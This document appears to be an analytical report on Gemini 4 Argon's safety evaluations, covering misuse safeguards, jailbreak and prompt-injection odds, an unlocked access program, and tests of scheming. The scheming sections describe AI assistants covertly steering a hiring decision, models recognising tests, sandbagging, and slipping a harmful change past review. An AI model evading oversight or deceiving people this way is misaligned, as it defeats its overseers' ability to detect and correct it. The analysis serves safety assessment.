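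This is useful evidence because nobody planted the flaw for a test. It was in real, messy software whose developers and users had presumably had years to find it. Keeping the name secret is sensible if hospitals are still running the vulnerable version. But the discovery is one success that Google chose to publicise, and its value as evidence depends on how many systems Wiz scanned, how many false alarms Argon raised, and whether the earlier models had the same time and tools. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, since an intruder may still have to exploit it unnoticed and get the data out.

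Two other tests cover more of the attack chain. Google tested Argon's ability to find vulnerabilities in complex codebases written in 20 programming languages. Wiz ran a black-box penetration test, in which the model probes live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon did better than 3.8 Flash Cyber, another Google model, at mapping the points where an attacker could get in, finding vulnerabilities, and producing evidence that they were real. Those are mostly early stages of an attack, so the 12 scenarios remain the main evidence that Argon can complete one. Neither test is an outside check, because Google ran the first and Wiz has ties to Google.

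### Scores on published benchmarks

Argon's scores on published cyber benchmarks are much less dramatic than its score on the scenarios. Google DeepMind compares it with Carbon and with models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Benchmark | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| ExploitGym | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% | 54.8% |
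| SEC-bench Pro | 83.4% | 85.4% | No score | 88.2% |

Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on CWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix security flaws, and scored slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. These results suggest that Argon was about as capable as its closest rival at security work. Argon also failed more than half of one attack benchmark, so it hasn't mastered hacking in general, and its score of 12 out of 12 partly reflects how difficult Google made that test.

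It is unclear who ran each of these tests. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), a machine-written audit of Google's launch claims, found that Google had produced Argon's score on ten of the 19 benchmarks in its launch table, but it is unclear whether the cyber benchmarks were among the ten. Even if they were, outsiders have a better chance of repeating a test that uses a public benchmark than one that uses a private set of scenarios.

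### "Google's own exam"

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at the technology research firm Greyhound Research, objected that the result on the 12 scenarios is "a score on Google's own exam". The objection is fair, because a company that sets its own test can choose tasks that suit its model, even without meaning to, and outsiders can't judge the difficulty of scenarios they haven't seen.

The likely direction of any bias in the score depends on what Google stood to gain. In a safety assessment, a developer would normally prefer a low score, because a high one brings extra duties and may delay the release, so an admission that the model solved everything is more believable than a claim that it solved nothing. But Google also promoted Argon as a model for cyber defence, and a perfect score on hard attacks helps to sell such a product. Gogia's objection weakens the score as advertising more than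 it weakens the safety verdict, because if the test was somewhat too easy, the verdict of "cannot rule out" would only be too cautious.

The Argon report also devotes about a page to independent external testing of cyberattack ability. It is unclear what those testers found, or whether they used Google's scenarios or their own. This matters for Gogia's point because rerunning the 12 scenarios could confirm that Argon solved them, but Google would still have chosen the tests. Outsiders who used their own networks could show whether the ability carries over to attacks that Google's team didn't design.

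The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran this kind of test on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI found that, when testers directed the model to and gave it network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and discover and exploit flaws on its own. AISI estimated that such tasks would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Google's 12 out of 12 for Argon is plausible because an outside body found similar abilities in a competing model, but AISI's tests can't confirm it. Both tests used vulnerable networks, so neither shows how such a model would do against a well-defended organisation.

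## Safeguards against misuse and who gets access

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical levels for biological weapons and cyberattack, so its case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early paper on how developers could justify releasing advanced AI, distinguishes arguments that a system cannot cause a catastrophe from arguments that control measures would prevent one. Google DeepMind could still make the first kind of argument for Gemini 3 Pro, but for Argon it has to make the second kind in these two domains. The most specific result is for biology, where outside testers who tried to break the safeguards unlocked fewer than 1% of the sub-tasks they tested.

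### A request's path through the safeguards

Google trains Argon to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or help with a biological weapon. Colantuoni's Italian news article *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello* (2026) reports that in Google's internal tests, Argon refused such requests and blocked more prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons than earlier models did. *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026), a blog post by Future AGI, a company that sells AI safeguards, reports that violations on a set of deliberately difficult prompts fell by nearly half. That could mean a drop from 20% to just over 10% or, far more reassuringly, from 0.2% to just over 0.1%.

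Training changes a model's tendencies but doesn't impose a fixed rule, so the model sometimes complies when it should refuse. Google therefore added three layers of protection that work while Argon is running. Future AGI describes them as tied to cyber and biological misuse.

In the first layer, smaller AI models screen each request together with the conversation around it. Context matters because a question about how a pathogen spreads is more worrying after a user has talked about hurting people than in a nursing student's revision notes. The smaller models cost much less to run than Argon, which makes it practical to check a lot of traffic.

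The screening has to be extremely accurate because almost all users are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are malicious, and a screening model catches 99% of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. It would flag 99 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If Google blocked every flagged conversation, about 99% of them would be harmless, and many of those would probably belong to biologists and security staff.

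The second layer consists of activation probes. As Argon processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. In its simplest form, it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are values that developers fit to examples of harmful and harmless requests. The system raises an alarm if p is above a chosen threshold. Google's probes may be more complicated than this. Their main advantage is that they don't depend only on wording, so they can catch inputs that look harmless, which is the purpose Colantuoni gives for them. They are also cheap, because Argon computes the activations anyway.

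The third layer keeps checking after Argon has started work. Zorz reported before the general release that monitors follow the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when needed. This is most useful for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A check on the initial request alone would miss an attack that looked like routine network maintenance at the start.

Google also monitors accounts after launch. It can limit, suspend or permanently end access for people who break its rules on prohibited use, and it can flag a project for manual review if suspicious activity continues, according to Future AGI. Google's report covers this in less than a page, but limiting how often someone can try to get past the safeguards can make a large difference. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)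 of succeeding at least once. If Google closes the account after ten attempts, that chance falls to about 10%, provided Google can keep banned users from coming back.

Someone other than the user can also misuse a model through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or piece of code that the user's agent will read. Colantuoni reports that Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of cases on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Future AGI adds that the figure covers 15 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can adjust to earlier results. If 0.7% is the success rate after all 15 attempts, Argon is very hard to hijack, but if it is the rate for each attempt, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time.

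### Coverage and robustness

Google evaluates the misuse safeguards on their coverage, which is how much harmful use they are designed to catch, and their robustness, which is how well they hold up when someone tries to get past them.

A good result on coverage can't make up for a bad result on robustness, or vice versa. If the safeguards cover a fraction c of harmful requests, and hold against a fraction r of the attacks on what they cover, then 1 − cr of the harmful requests get through. With 90% coverage and 99% robustness, about 11% get through, and nearly all of these are requests the safeguards weren't designed to stop.

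Deciding what safeguards should cover is harder in cybersecurity than in biology. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, but a security team may need the same exploit as a criminal, to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) makes this point about the company's own models. Anthropic blocks most cyber work in its generally available models while it tries to reduce false alarms for programmers who are just writing secure code. Google faces a similar decision with Argon. Zorz reported that two weeks before general release, Google was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers.

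Google evaluates coverage for cyber and for CBRN weapons, but robustness only for cyber and for chemical and biological harm. Leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons is reasonable because Google had already ruled out even the tracked level for them. It had also ruled out that level for chemical weapons, so its chemical robustness tests go beyond what its findings required. Google also assesses how severe jailbreaks are, which is better than only counting them, because a jailbreak that reveals a textbook fact matters much less than one that reveals an entire attack plan.

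It is unclear how Argon scored on coverage in either domain, or how well its cyber safeguards held up under attack. The lack of a public cyber result is the more serious omission, because the model solved every attack scenario Google gave it.

Neither evaluation has a section on manipulation, although Google's record there is poor. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation, even without a jailbreak. In the same evaluation, models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with almost no requests on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards did not cover this kind of persuasion, so even perfect resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented it.

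### What "fewer than 1% of sub-tasks" means

A sub-task is presumably one piece of the work that a biological attack would require. The figure of less than 1% is therefore a share of sub-tasks, not of attackers, attempts or conversations. If the testers worked on 500 sub-tasks, for example, they unlocked at most four, but they could have made thousands of attempts.

The result is good evidence that the testers did not find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any question. If they had, they would have unlocked most of the sub-tasks. The result also suggests that someone who needed Argon's help at every stage of an attack would be unlikely to get it.

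The figure is less reassuring about a trained biologist, who might need help with only one or two difficult steps. For that person, which sub-tasks the testers unlocked matters more than how many. A single sub-task that solves the hardest part of an attack could add a lot of risk, while four that repeat textbook material would add almost none.

The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. A few people with a week are much less likely to find a weakness than a large team with months, a budget and a description of how the safeguards work. It is unclear how large the external team was, what time, budget and information it had, or how many sub-tasks it attempted. Without those details, readers can conclude that the safeguards can withstand some expert effort, but they can't tell how much.

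### The record of Gemini 3.1 Pro

The safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon's predecessor, did badly in an independent test less than three months before Argon's general release. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions for its new AI Security Leaderboard. It broke the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and a rival model, Grok 4.5, for under $300 each. It did not break those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

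Anyone planning a serious attack could afford $300. The two models that resisted attack show that better protection was already possible. FAR.AI launched the leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers were already using in their products, so Google could have met it without inventing new ones.

Argon's safeguards do seem considerably stronger. Future AGI says Argon adds real-time screening for cyber and biological misuse. Zorz reported that Google was strengthening its protections before the broad release and that internal and external red teams had tested them. Given the result on biological sub-tasks, it would also be surprising if a few hundred dollars were still enough to break the biological safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated FAR.AI's test on Argon. A repeat would be especially useful because it would compare Google's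 new safeguards with its rivals' on a test that Google did not design.

Extra layers may also add less protection than they appear to. If three layers each independently missed 10% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But layers that a single company builds from similar examples are likely to miss some of the same attacks. In 2025, FAR.AI reported that an attack designed for layered defences succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios, while conventional attacks succeeded in none. A low success rate for Argon's testers is therefore much stronger evidence that the safeguards work if the testers designed their attacks for Argon's layers.

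### The Fairwind Program

Vetted defenders can use Argon without its cyber guardrails through the Fairwind Program, which began before the model's release. Flynn (2026) announced the program on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with access limited to governments and trusted partners. At first, members got a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, a tool for finding and repairing software flaws, according to GadgetBond's *What is Google’s Fairwind Program?* (2026). Google added Argon four weeks later and widened access to the program when it released the model to everyone else, as Colantuoni reported.

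Google's criteria for a trusted partner are unclear, but a similar offer in Japan gives some idea of the organisations it has in mind. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* lists government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure as the recipients of early access to CodeMender and Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. It is also unclear whether Google vets individual employees or only their employer, which matters because a large bank may have thousands of people who could use the model.

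Descriptions of the unlocked version mention only cyber guardrails, so the protections against weapons misuse presumably stay on. The main remaining check on cyber misuse appears to be the vetting. In November 2026, Google also added controls for AI agents in CodeMender and in its integrations with Wiz (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*). Such controls can keep a defender's agent from doing damage by accident, but they don't necessarily stop a member who wants to attack someone. It is unclear whether Google monitors members' use of Argon for signs of such intent.

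Anthropic runs a comparable program with three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and each level includes the company's most capable models. Separate levels have an advantage over a single unlocked version because a team that only reviews code doesn't need a model that will also break into networks. Google may make similar distinctions within Fairwind, but the accounts of Argon's release describe only one version without cyber guardrails.

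The argument for Fairwind is that defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. If Google applied the same guardrails to everyone, defenders who follow the rules would lose much of Argon's help, while attackers could look for a less protected model elsewhere. Early access also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before the public gets the model. For Argon, that head start was only two weeks, which is enough time to find a flaw and write a patch, but a hospital may need longer to install it.

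The main security argument against Fairwind is that it creates a way around the cyber safeguards, however well they work. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login would have a model that doesn't refuse. This risk grows with the number of members. If each has a 1% chance per year of such a breach, the chance of at least one is about 18% with 20 members and 87% with 200. Each new member can also fix more flaws, so expanding the program may still be right, but the case for each addition gets weaker once the organisations with the most important systems have joined.

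iMagazine's *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a Polish opinion column, objects to the power that the program gives Google. On this view, governments that let an autonomous AI patch their software are handing Big Tech the keys to the state's infrastructure, and they do it because they have no alternative. Governments already depend on private companies for operating systems and cloud services, so the dependence isn't new. But an AI that can find, confirm and patch flaws without human help may also reveal to its provider where a government is vulnerable. Governments therefore have good reason to ask what Google can see and how long it keeps the information.

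### The safety case

Google's framework requires a safety case for a model at a critical level. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's general strategy against misuse, which combines safeguards on the model with monitoring, restricted access and security. Applied to Argon, this strategy gives an argument with six premises:

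1. Google's threat models include the main ways in which people could use Argon to cause severe harm.
2. The safeguards cover the requests that those attacks would involve.
3. The safeguards hold against people who are determined to get past them.
4. Google notices failures after launch and responds before they lead to severe harm.
5. Organisations with wider access don't misuse it or let others use it.
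6. Nobody steals the model's weights.

If all six are true, very few people can use Argon's dangerous abilities against others, so the expected harm from releasing it stays below the critical level, even if the model without safeguards is above that level.

Little public evidence supports the premise about theft. It is unclear whether Google states that Argon met the recommended standard, Security Level 2+. The safety and security mitigations part of Google's report has sections on training, safeguards, monitoring, AI control and trusted access, but none on protecting the weights. Argon's release doesn't show that it met the standard, because the recommended level isn't mandatory.

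A theft would defeat all the other protections, but it would take a skilled intruder or an insider. Anyone with an account can try to get past the safeguards, which makes their robustness the weakest premise. People who want to misuse the model may outnumber the testers, and they can keep trying for as long as Google keeps the model available. If one of them publishes a method that works, the others can use it without any skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards also took little effort to break in the most recent independent comparison.

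Google can partly make up for this by responding quickly. Argon runs on Google's own computers, so the company can update its filters for every user as soon as it learns of a new jailbreak. A quick response helps more against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. An attacker may be able to use a working exploit the same day, but someone who gets dangerous biological advice still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which gives Google and the authorities time to act.

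The premise about robustness is therefore weakest for cyber, where a single failure can do harm before Google notices it. To support the premise, Google would need to show how much time and money skilled outsiders needed to break Argon's cyber safeguards, and how quickly Google's monitoring detected them.

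## Tests of stealth and situational awareness

A model could be dangerous even without a malicious user if it secretly pursued aims that its developers didn't intend, which AI researchers call scheming. Google tests two abilities that a scheming model would need: stealth, to evade the people and systems monitoring it, and situational awareness, to understand the setting it works in. Argon passed 14 of 15 challenges, and Google could not rule out that the model had reached the tracked level for these abilities.

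A year earlier, Google DeepMind's researchers used low scores on nearly the same tests to argue that the models of the time could not do severe harm by scheming. Google can't make that argument for Argon, which may be able to scheme, so it has to show that the model won't try or won't succeed.

### The argument from inability

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, set out the earlier argument as a safety case. They didn't try to show that a model shares its developers' aims, which is very hard to establish. They argued instead that the model's aims wouldn't matter yet:

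1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

A model needs situational awareness because it can't choose a strategy that works in its environment if it doesn't understand where it is running. The argument about stealth relies on a comparison with employees. Companies use code review and security monitoring on their staff, and Phuong and colleagues say this has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If an AI faces oversight at least as strong, and resembles a human employee in the relevant ways, it would need the same rare skill, which they set at the 95th percentile of human ability.

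The comparison between models and employees is questionable. A dishonest employee usually works among honest colleagues who may notice the dishonesty. If a model is misaligned, all its copies probably are too, and one copy may be checking another's work. Models also write code much faster than people can read it.

Still, the argument makes testing much easier. Testers can tell a model to be stealthy or break the rules and see how well it does, without having to guess what it would do of its own accord.

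### What the tests measure

In a stealth challenge, the model has an official task, a secret side task that conflicts with it, and some form of oversight. The settings are ordinary office jobs, such as handling email, answering customer support tickets and advising someone on whom to hire. The automated monitors have access to the model's actions but not its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Phuong and colleagues withheld this reasoning because they wanted their argument to hold for a model without special safeguards.

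In the situational awareness challenges, the model works as an agent on a simulated user's computer. Something about its own set-up, which it hasn't been told about, prevents it from finishing the task. It has to notice the restriction, work out the cause and deal with it. This requires the model to apply what it knows about language models to itself and to look for information it doesn't have.

The hiring challenge produced the most worrying result in 2025. People who decided alone, or with an honest AI assistant, chose the better candidate about 97% of the time. The researchers gave the assistant the secret goal of getting the weaker candidate hired. It succeeded without arousing suspicion in 45% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human researchers who played the assistant did so in 32%. These differences were not statistically significant. Much of the gap between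 the models and the humans may come from typing speed, since Pro's success rate fell by 8 percentage points when the researchers delayed its replies.

The same generation of models did badly at a challenge that required them to sabotage a user's plans without leaving evidence. None succeeded in 50 attempts, and their average scores were below 20 out of 100, compared with 76 for the best human participants. Most of the models found the information they needed to understand the situation, but they rarely found a way to act on it undetected.

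### How high the bar is

Phuong and colleagues gave each model 50 attempts at each challenge. A model passes a situational awareness challenge if it succeeds in more than 20% of its attempts, which means at least 11. It passes a stealth challenge if it does better than the top half of the people who tried it. The safety case holds as long as the model passes fewer than 80% of the stealth challenges or fewer than 80% of the situational awareness challenges. The researchers admit the exact numbers are "inevitably somewhat arbitrary".

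Reaching the top half of a group is much easier than reaching the 95th percentile. The researchers chose the lower threshold because they had few people to compare with, only five on some challenges. A random group of five has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of including nobody from the top 5%, so it can't show how good the best people are.

A low bar is the cautious choice for an argument from inability, because a model that can't clear it is presumably well below the best humans. But a model that clears it might still be far below the 95th percentile. On the customer support challenge, the human participants scored unexpectedly low, and Phuong and colleagues suspect that people took the long, complicated task less seriously than the models did. A model could therefore beat the human baseline on that challenge by outscoring two or three people who weren't trying very hard.

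None of this affected the 2025 verdict. The researchers tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and counted two of five stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges as passed. Either result alone would have supported the safety case.

### Argon's score

The 2025 suite had 16 challenges and Google tested Argon on 15, so Google must have changed the suite. It most likely dropped one stealth challenge and kept all eleven on situational awareness. The hiring challenge would be the natural one to drop because it needs new human participants for every model.

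This would also fit the claim that Argon beat the human baseline on all four stealth tests. The claim remains unconfirmed, and it is unclear which challenge Argon failed. Under the 2025 rule, the answer decides whether the old safety case still holds:

| Result | Stealth | Situational awareness | Does the 2025 safety case hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested in 2025 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | Yes, on both abilities |
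| Argon, if it failed a situational awareness challenge | 4 of 4 (100%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | No |
| Argon, if it failed a stealth challenge | 3 of 4 (75%) | 11 of 11 (100%) | Yes, but only on stealth |

Google's verdict suggests that Argon passed all four stealth tests, since under the old rule Google could have declared the model incapable if it had failed one. But the verdict doesn't prove this, because Google may have changed the rule or decided that three out of four was too close. Either decision would have been right, as it makes little sense to let one challenge determine whether a model is safe.

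Argon's score also doesn't show that it is good at scheming in practice. A model can pass a situational awareness challenge while failing 39 of its 50 attempts, and a model that was really scheming might not get a second attempt once someone had noticed the first. Argon's success rate on each challenge would be much more informative than the number of challenges it passed, but those rates are unclear.

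Even so, the progress is striking. The main Gemini models in the 2025 tests date from that spring, and about eighteen months later Argon passed nearly every test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) had pointed out that the argument from inability was unlikely to last, because developers are actively trying to build many of the abilities that would undermine it. For example, an agent that notices a broken tool and works out what is wrong is a better product, and it is also more likely to pass a situational awareness test.

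The result has formal consequences only because Google added the tracked level in the same month. Version 3.0 of the framework had thresholds for misalignment but no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google's rules don't require a safety case for a model that may be able to scheme, although its researchers published one for models that couldn't.

### What has to replace inability

The probability that a model causes severe harm by scheming can be written as

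P(harm) = P(A) × P(E | A) × P(H | A, E)

where A means that the model has harmful aims and acts on them, E means that it evades oversight, and H means that severe harm results. The argument from inability kept the second factor close to zero, so Google didn't need to know the first. If the factors were 2%, 50% and 10%, the risk would be one in 1,000. Better oversight that cut the second factor to 5% would reduce the risk to one in 10,000.

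Google can try to show that Argon is very unlikely to have harmful aims. It can also strengthen oversight until even a stealthy model would probably fail, or restrict the model's access so that an unnoticed action does limited damage. The framework allows Google to rely on the first approach alone.

Better oversight seems the sounder basis. Google can measure how well it works by telling a model to get past it and counting the failures, without needing to know the model's goals. Google oversees its internal agents with AI control measures, including monitoring and prevention. Reading the chain of thought is an obvious addition to the oversight in the 2025 tests, although a small Google training run that Cheng describes suggests some kinds of training can make written reasoning less revealing.

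Evidence about a model's aims is harder to get. Testers can watch how the model behaves when nobody tells it to scheme, but good behaviour is convincing only if the model would have behaved the same way outside the test. Argon's high situational awareness score is a reason to doubt that it would, because a model with this ability is better able to recognise a test.

### When a model recognises a test

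*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model had privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The rate was especially high in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. Mythos is a rival's model, and it is unclear how often Argon suspects that it is in a test.

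Google may learn almost nothing from a model's good behaviour in tests if the model can recognise them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model secretly has harmful aims. A harmless model behaves well throughout the tests 99% of the time, and a harmful one that can't recognise a test does so only 20% of the time. If the model behaves well, the chance that it has harmful aims falls from 5% to about 1%. But if a harmful model recognises the tests and therefore behaves well 95% of the time, the same good behaviour lowers the chance only to 4.8%.

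A model may notice that a scenario is artificial without having anything to hide, since many test scenarios are artificial enough for a capable reader to notice. Testers can't easily tell this harmless awareness from the kind that changes behaviour. They can make scenarios more realistic, or compare how a model acts when it mentions a test with how it acts when it doesn't, but the comparison fails if the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

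A related problem is that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of ability to avoid restrictions. Google's weapons chapter has a short section on this and on awareness of being tested, but it is unclear what Google found, or whether it looked for deliberate underperformance in other domains.

On other tests, Argon solved every cyberattack scenario and gave measurable help with biological weapons, so it clearly wasn't hiding all its dangerous abilities. It passed all but one of the challenges testing stealth and situational awareness, so it could have deliberately failed at most one. A scheming model that recognised a stealth test would have good reason to fail it, so Argon's high score is, if anything, very slight evidence that it wasn't scheming at the time.

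Underperformance matters more where Google found no cause for concern, as it did for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model could in principle hide its ability in those fields alone. It isn't obvious why it would do so while helping with biology, but Google should still explain how it checked.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can no longer be the main basis for keeping AI under control. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, collecting data while they run, handling incidents, and requiring developers to renew their authorisation. These measures would help with a model that behaves well only in tests, because real use gives it more chances to slip up, but they would help much less if the first serious incident were catastrophic.

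### Google's overall assessment

Google also made a "holistic assessment" of loss-of-control risk, which goes beyond the challenges and takes up about eleven pages of the Argon report. It begins with the main findings and the scope of the analysis, followed by about six pages of details, three on key assumptions, and a short summary. Google's conclusions, its assumptions, and its estimate of the remaining risk are unclear. Argon's release implies that Google's governance body accepted that risk.

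The assumptions deserve the most scrutiny, because they were the weakest part of the 2025 safety case. Barrett and colleagues reviewed that case with a team of six, who spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised it for its clear structure, for making the tests public, and for being more explicit than most public arguments for releasing a frontier model. But they also found that it left out much of what an outsider needs to judge the argument. Some of their objections are now moot, such as the one questioning whether the literature supports "basic" situational awareness as the minimum for severe harm, but others apply equally to any argument Google makes about Argon.

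The safety case never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a definition, two people could agree on everything a model might do and still disagree about whether the safety case holds.

Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell exactly which system the safety case covered or who would be using it. A language model alone can do much less than the same model with tools, long-term memory and software that lets it work for hours. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android, Chrome and Search. Argon's access inside Google matters at least as much as its score on the stealth tests.

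Their most important objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both disasters happened without any secret plan, because a single change got through the normal checks.

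These examples don't fully refute the safety case. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. A model that wanted to cause such a disaster would still have to get the harmful change past review. But it might need to do so only once, and it wouldn't have to stay hidden afterwards, which is much easier than keeping up a deception for months. In both cases, ordinary oversight failed to stop the harmful change even though nobody was trying to evade it. Google should therefore take little comfort from any evidence that Argon's stealth is still below the 95th percentile.

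Barrett and colleagues also describe how more than one model could contribute to harm. A model could weaken Google's safety systems without visible damage, and a more capable successor could then exploit the weakness. The first model might not be misaligned, since staff who rely too heavily on AI may stop checking its work. An assessment of only whether Argon itself could cause a disaster would miss this risk. The 2025 safety case was also unclear about whether it covered harm caused by a person and a scheming model together, and Google still assesses misuse and misalignment as separate domains in its framework.

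Any such assessment may also go out of date quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Argon's general release, and Mowshowitz (2026) judged it a large improvement over Argon in *AI #192*. As with the cyberattack scenarios, Argon's score on the stealth and situational awareness challenges leaves almost no room to measure the difference between the two models.

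## Whether the model speeds up AI research

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, beginning with Argon. If AI now does enough of the research to explain that pace, later models could arrive even faster. Google concluded in the Argon report that its research as a whole had not sped up significantly. Less than seven weeks later, the press reported that the head of Google DeepMind had said in an interview that AI's help with research was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

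### How research could outrun safeguards

The danger is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps even more with the next one. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time for the next by 20%. Five generations would then take about 40 months instead of 60, and the fifth would take less than five months. A one-off cut of 20% would have a much smaller effect, because every later generation would still take 9.6 months.

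Safeguards may not speed up at the same rate as AI research. Outside reviewers worked for three months on Google's 2025 safety case on scheming, and Google released its four Gemini 4 models in less than half that time. Google also treats a model's ability to do AI research as a risk that makes other risks worse. Someone with enough computing power who stole a model that could automate AI research might soon build models far more dangerous than any that Google's other thresholds describe.

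Google's acceleration level applies once AI progress has sped up "substantially", which Google does not quantify. Its automation level applies to a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams. At either level, Google needs a safety case before release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development. It could therefore keep training a successor while writing the safety case, although faster progress towards successors is the main danger here. Only the requirement to secure the model's weights also applies to development.

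Google assesses Argon against the two levels in about two pages, followed by a broader five-page assessment with two findings. Google's formal verdict is unclear, and so is whether it gave Argon research tasks. The known evidence for the two findings comes from Google's own experience developing AI.

### A steady index and a score above the trend

Google DeepMind's first finding is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. "End-to-end" presumably refers to the whole process, from an idea to a better model. AI can greatly speed up one step without reducing the total time by much. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, gives an example from 2025, when Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster. That cut the overall training time by only about 1%, which implies that the part had taken up about a twentieth of it.

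The same arithmetic applies to research. If programming takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 73% as long as before. Even with instant programming, it would take 70% as long, because the remaining time goes to other work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results.

Google bases the finding on an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Such an index combines scores on many tests into one number, so that a developer can follow progress across generations of models. It is unclear which tests Google includes or how it weights them.

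Those choices can determine whether progress looks steady. Suppose successive models answer 50%, 75% and 87.5% of questions correctly. An index based on the percentages would show progress slowing, because the second gain is half the first, while one that counts how many times the error rate has halved would show steady progress. Google's finding would be more convincing if the trend stayed straight under several reasonable ways of calculating the index.

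Argon scored above the trend, which is consistent with acceleration. According to Decrypt, Google credited the score to more computing power and organisational investment. This explanation is plausible, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. But outsiders can't check it without knowing how much computing power went into Argon and earlier models, and how much additional computing power usually raises the index.

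Argon scored 53 on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That was 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two things could explain such a jump without AI having sped up the research. Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line, and Argon was its first model above that class in over seven months. If the trend in Google's internal index includes Flash models, a larger model could land above the trend because of its size alone. Google was also catching up, and a lab in that position can sometimes copy ideas that its rivals have already shown to work.

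### Who writes the code

The second finding is that some components of AI research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The figures behind it, as given in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), measure three different things:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Production code that AI writes | More than 75% |
| Code changes with heavy AI involvement | 44% in April 2026, 91% in September |
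| Code changes that need repeated human guidance or contributions | About 88% |

A code change is a set of edits that a programmer or an AI submits as a unit. "Heavy" involvement seems to mean that AI did about three quarters of the work on a change. It is unclear how Google divides the credit when a person rewrites part of the AI's code.

The last two figures are compatible because most changes evidently involve both a person and an AI. If both percentages cover the same set of changes, at least 79% (91 + 88 − 100) had heavy AI involvement and also needed repeated guidance or a contribution from a person. About 12% needed neither form of human help, though people may still have requested and approved those changes.

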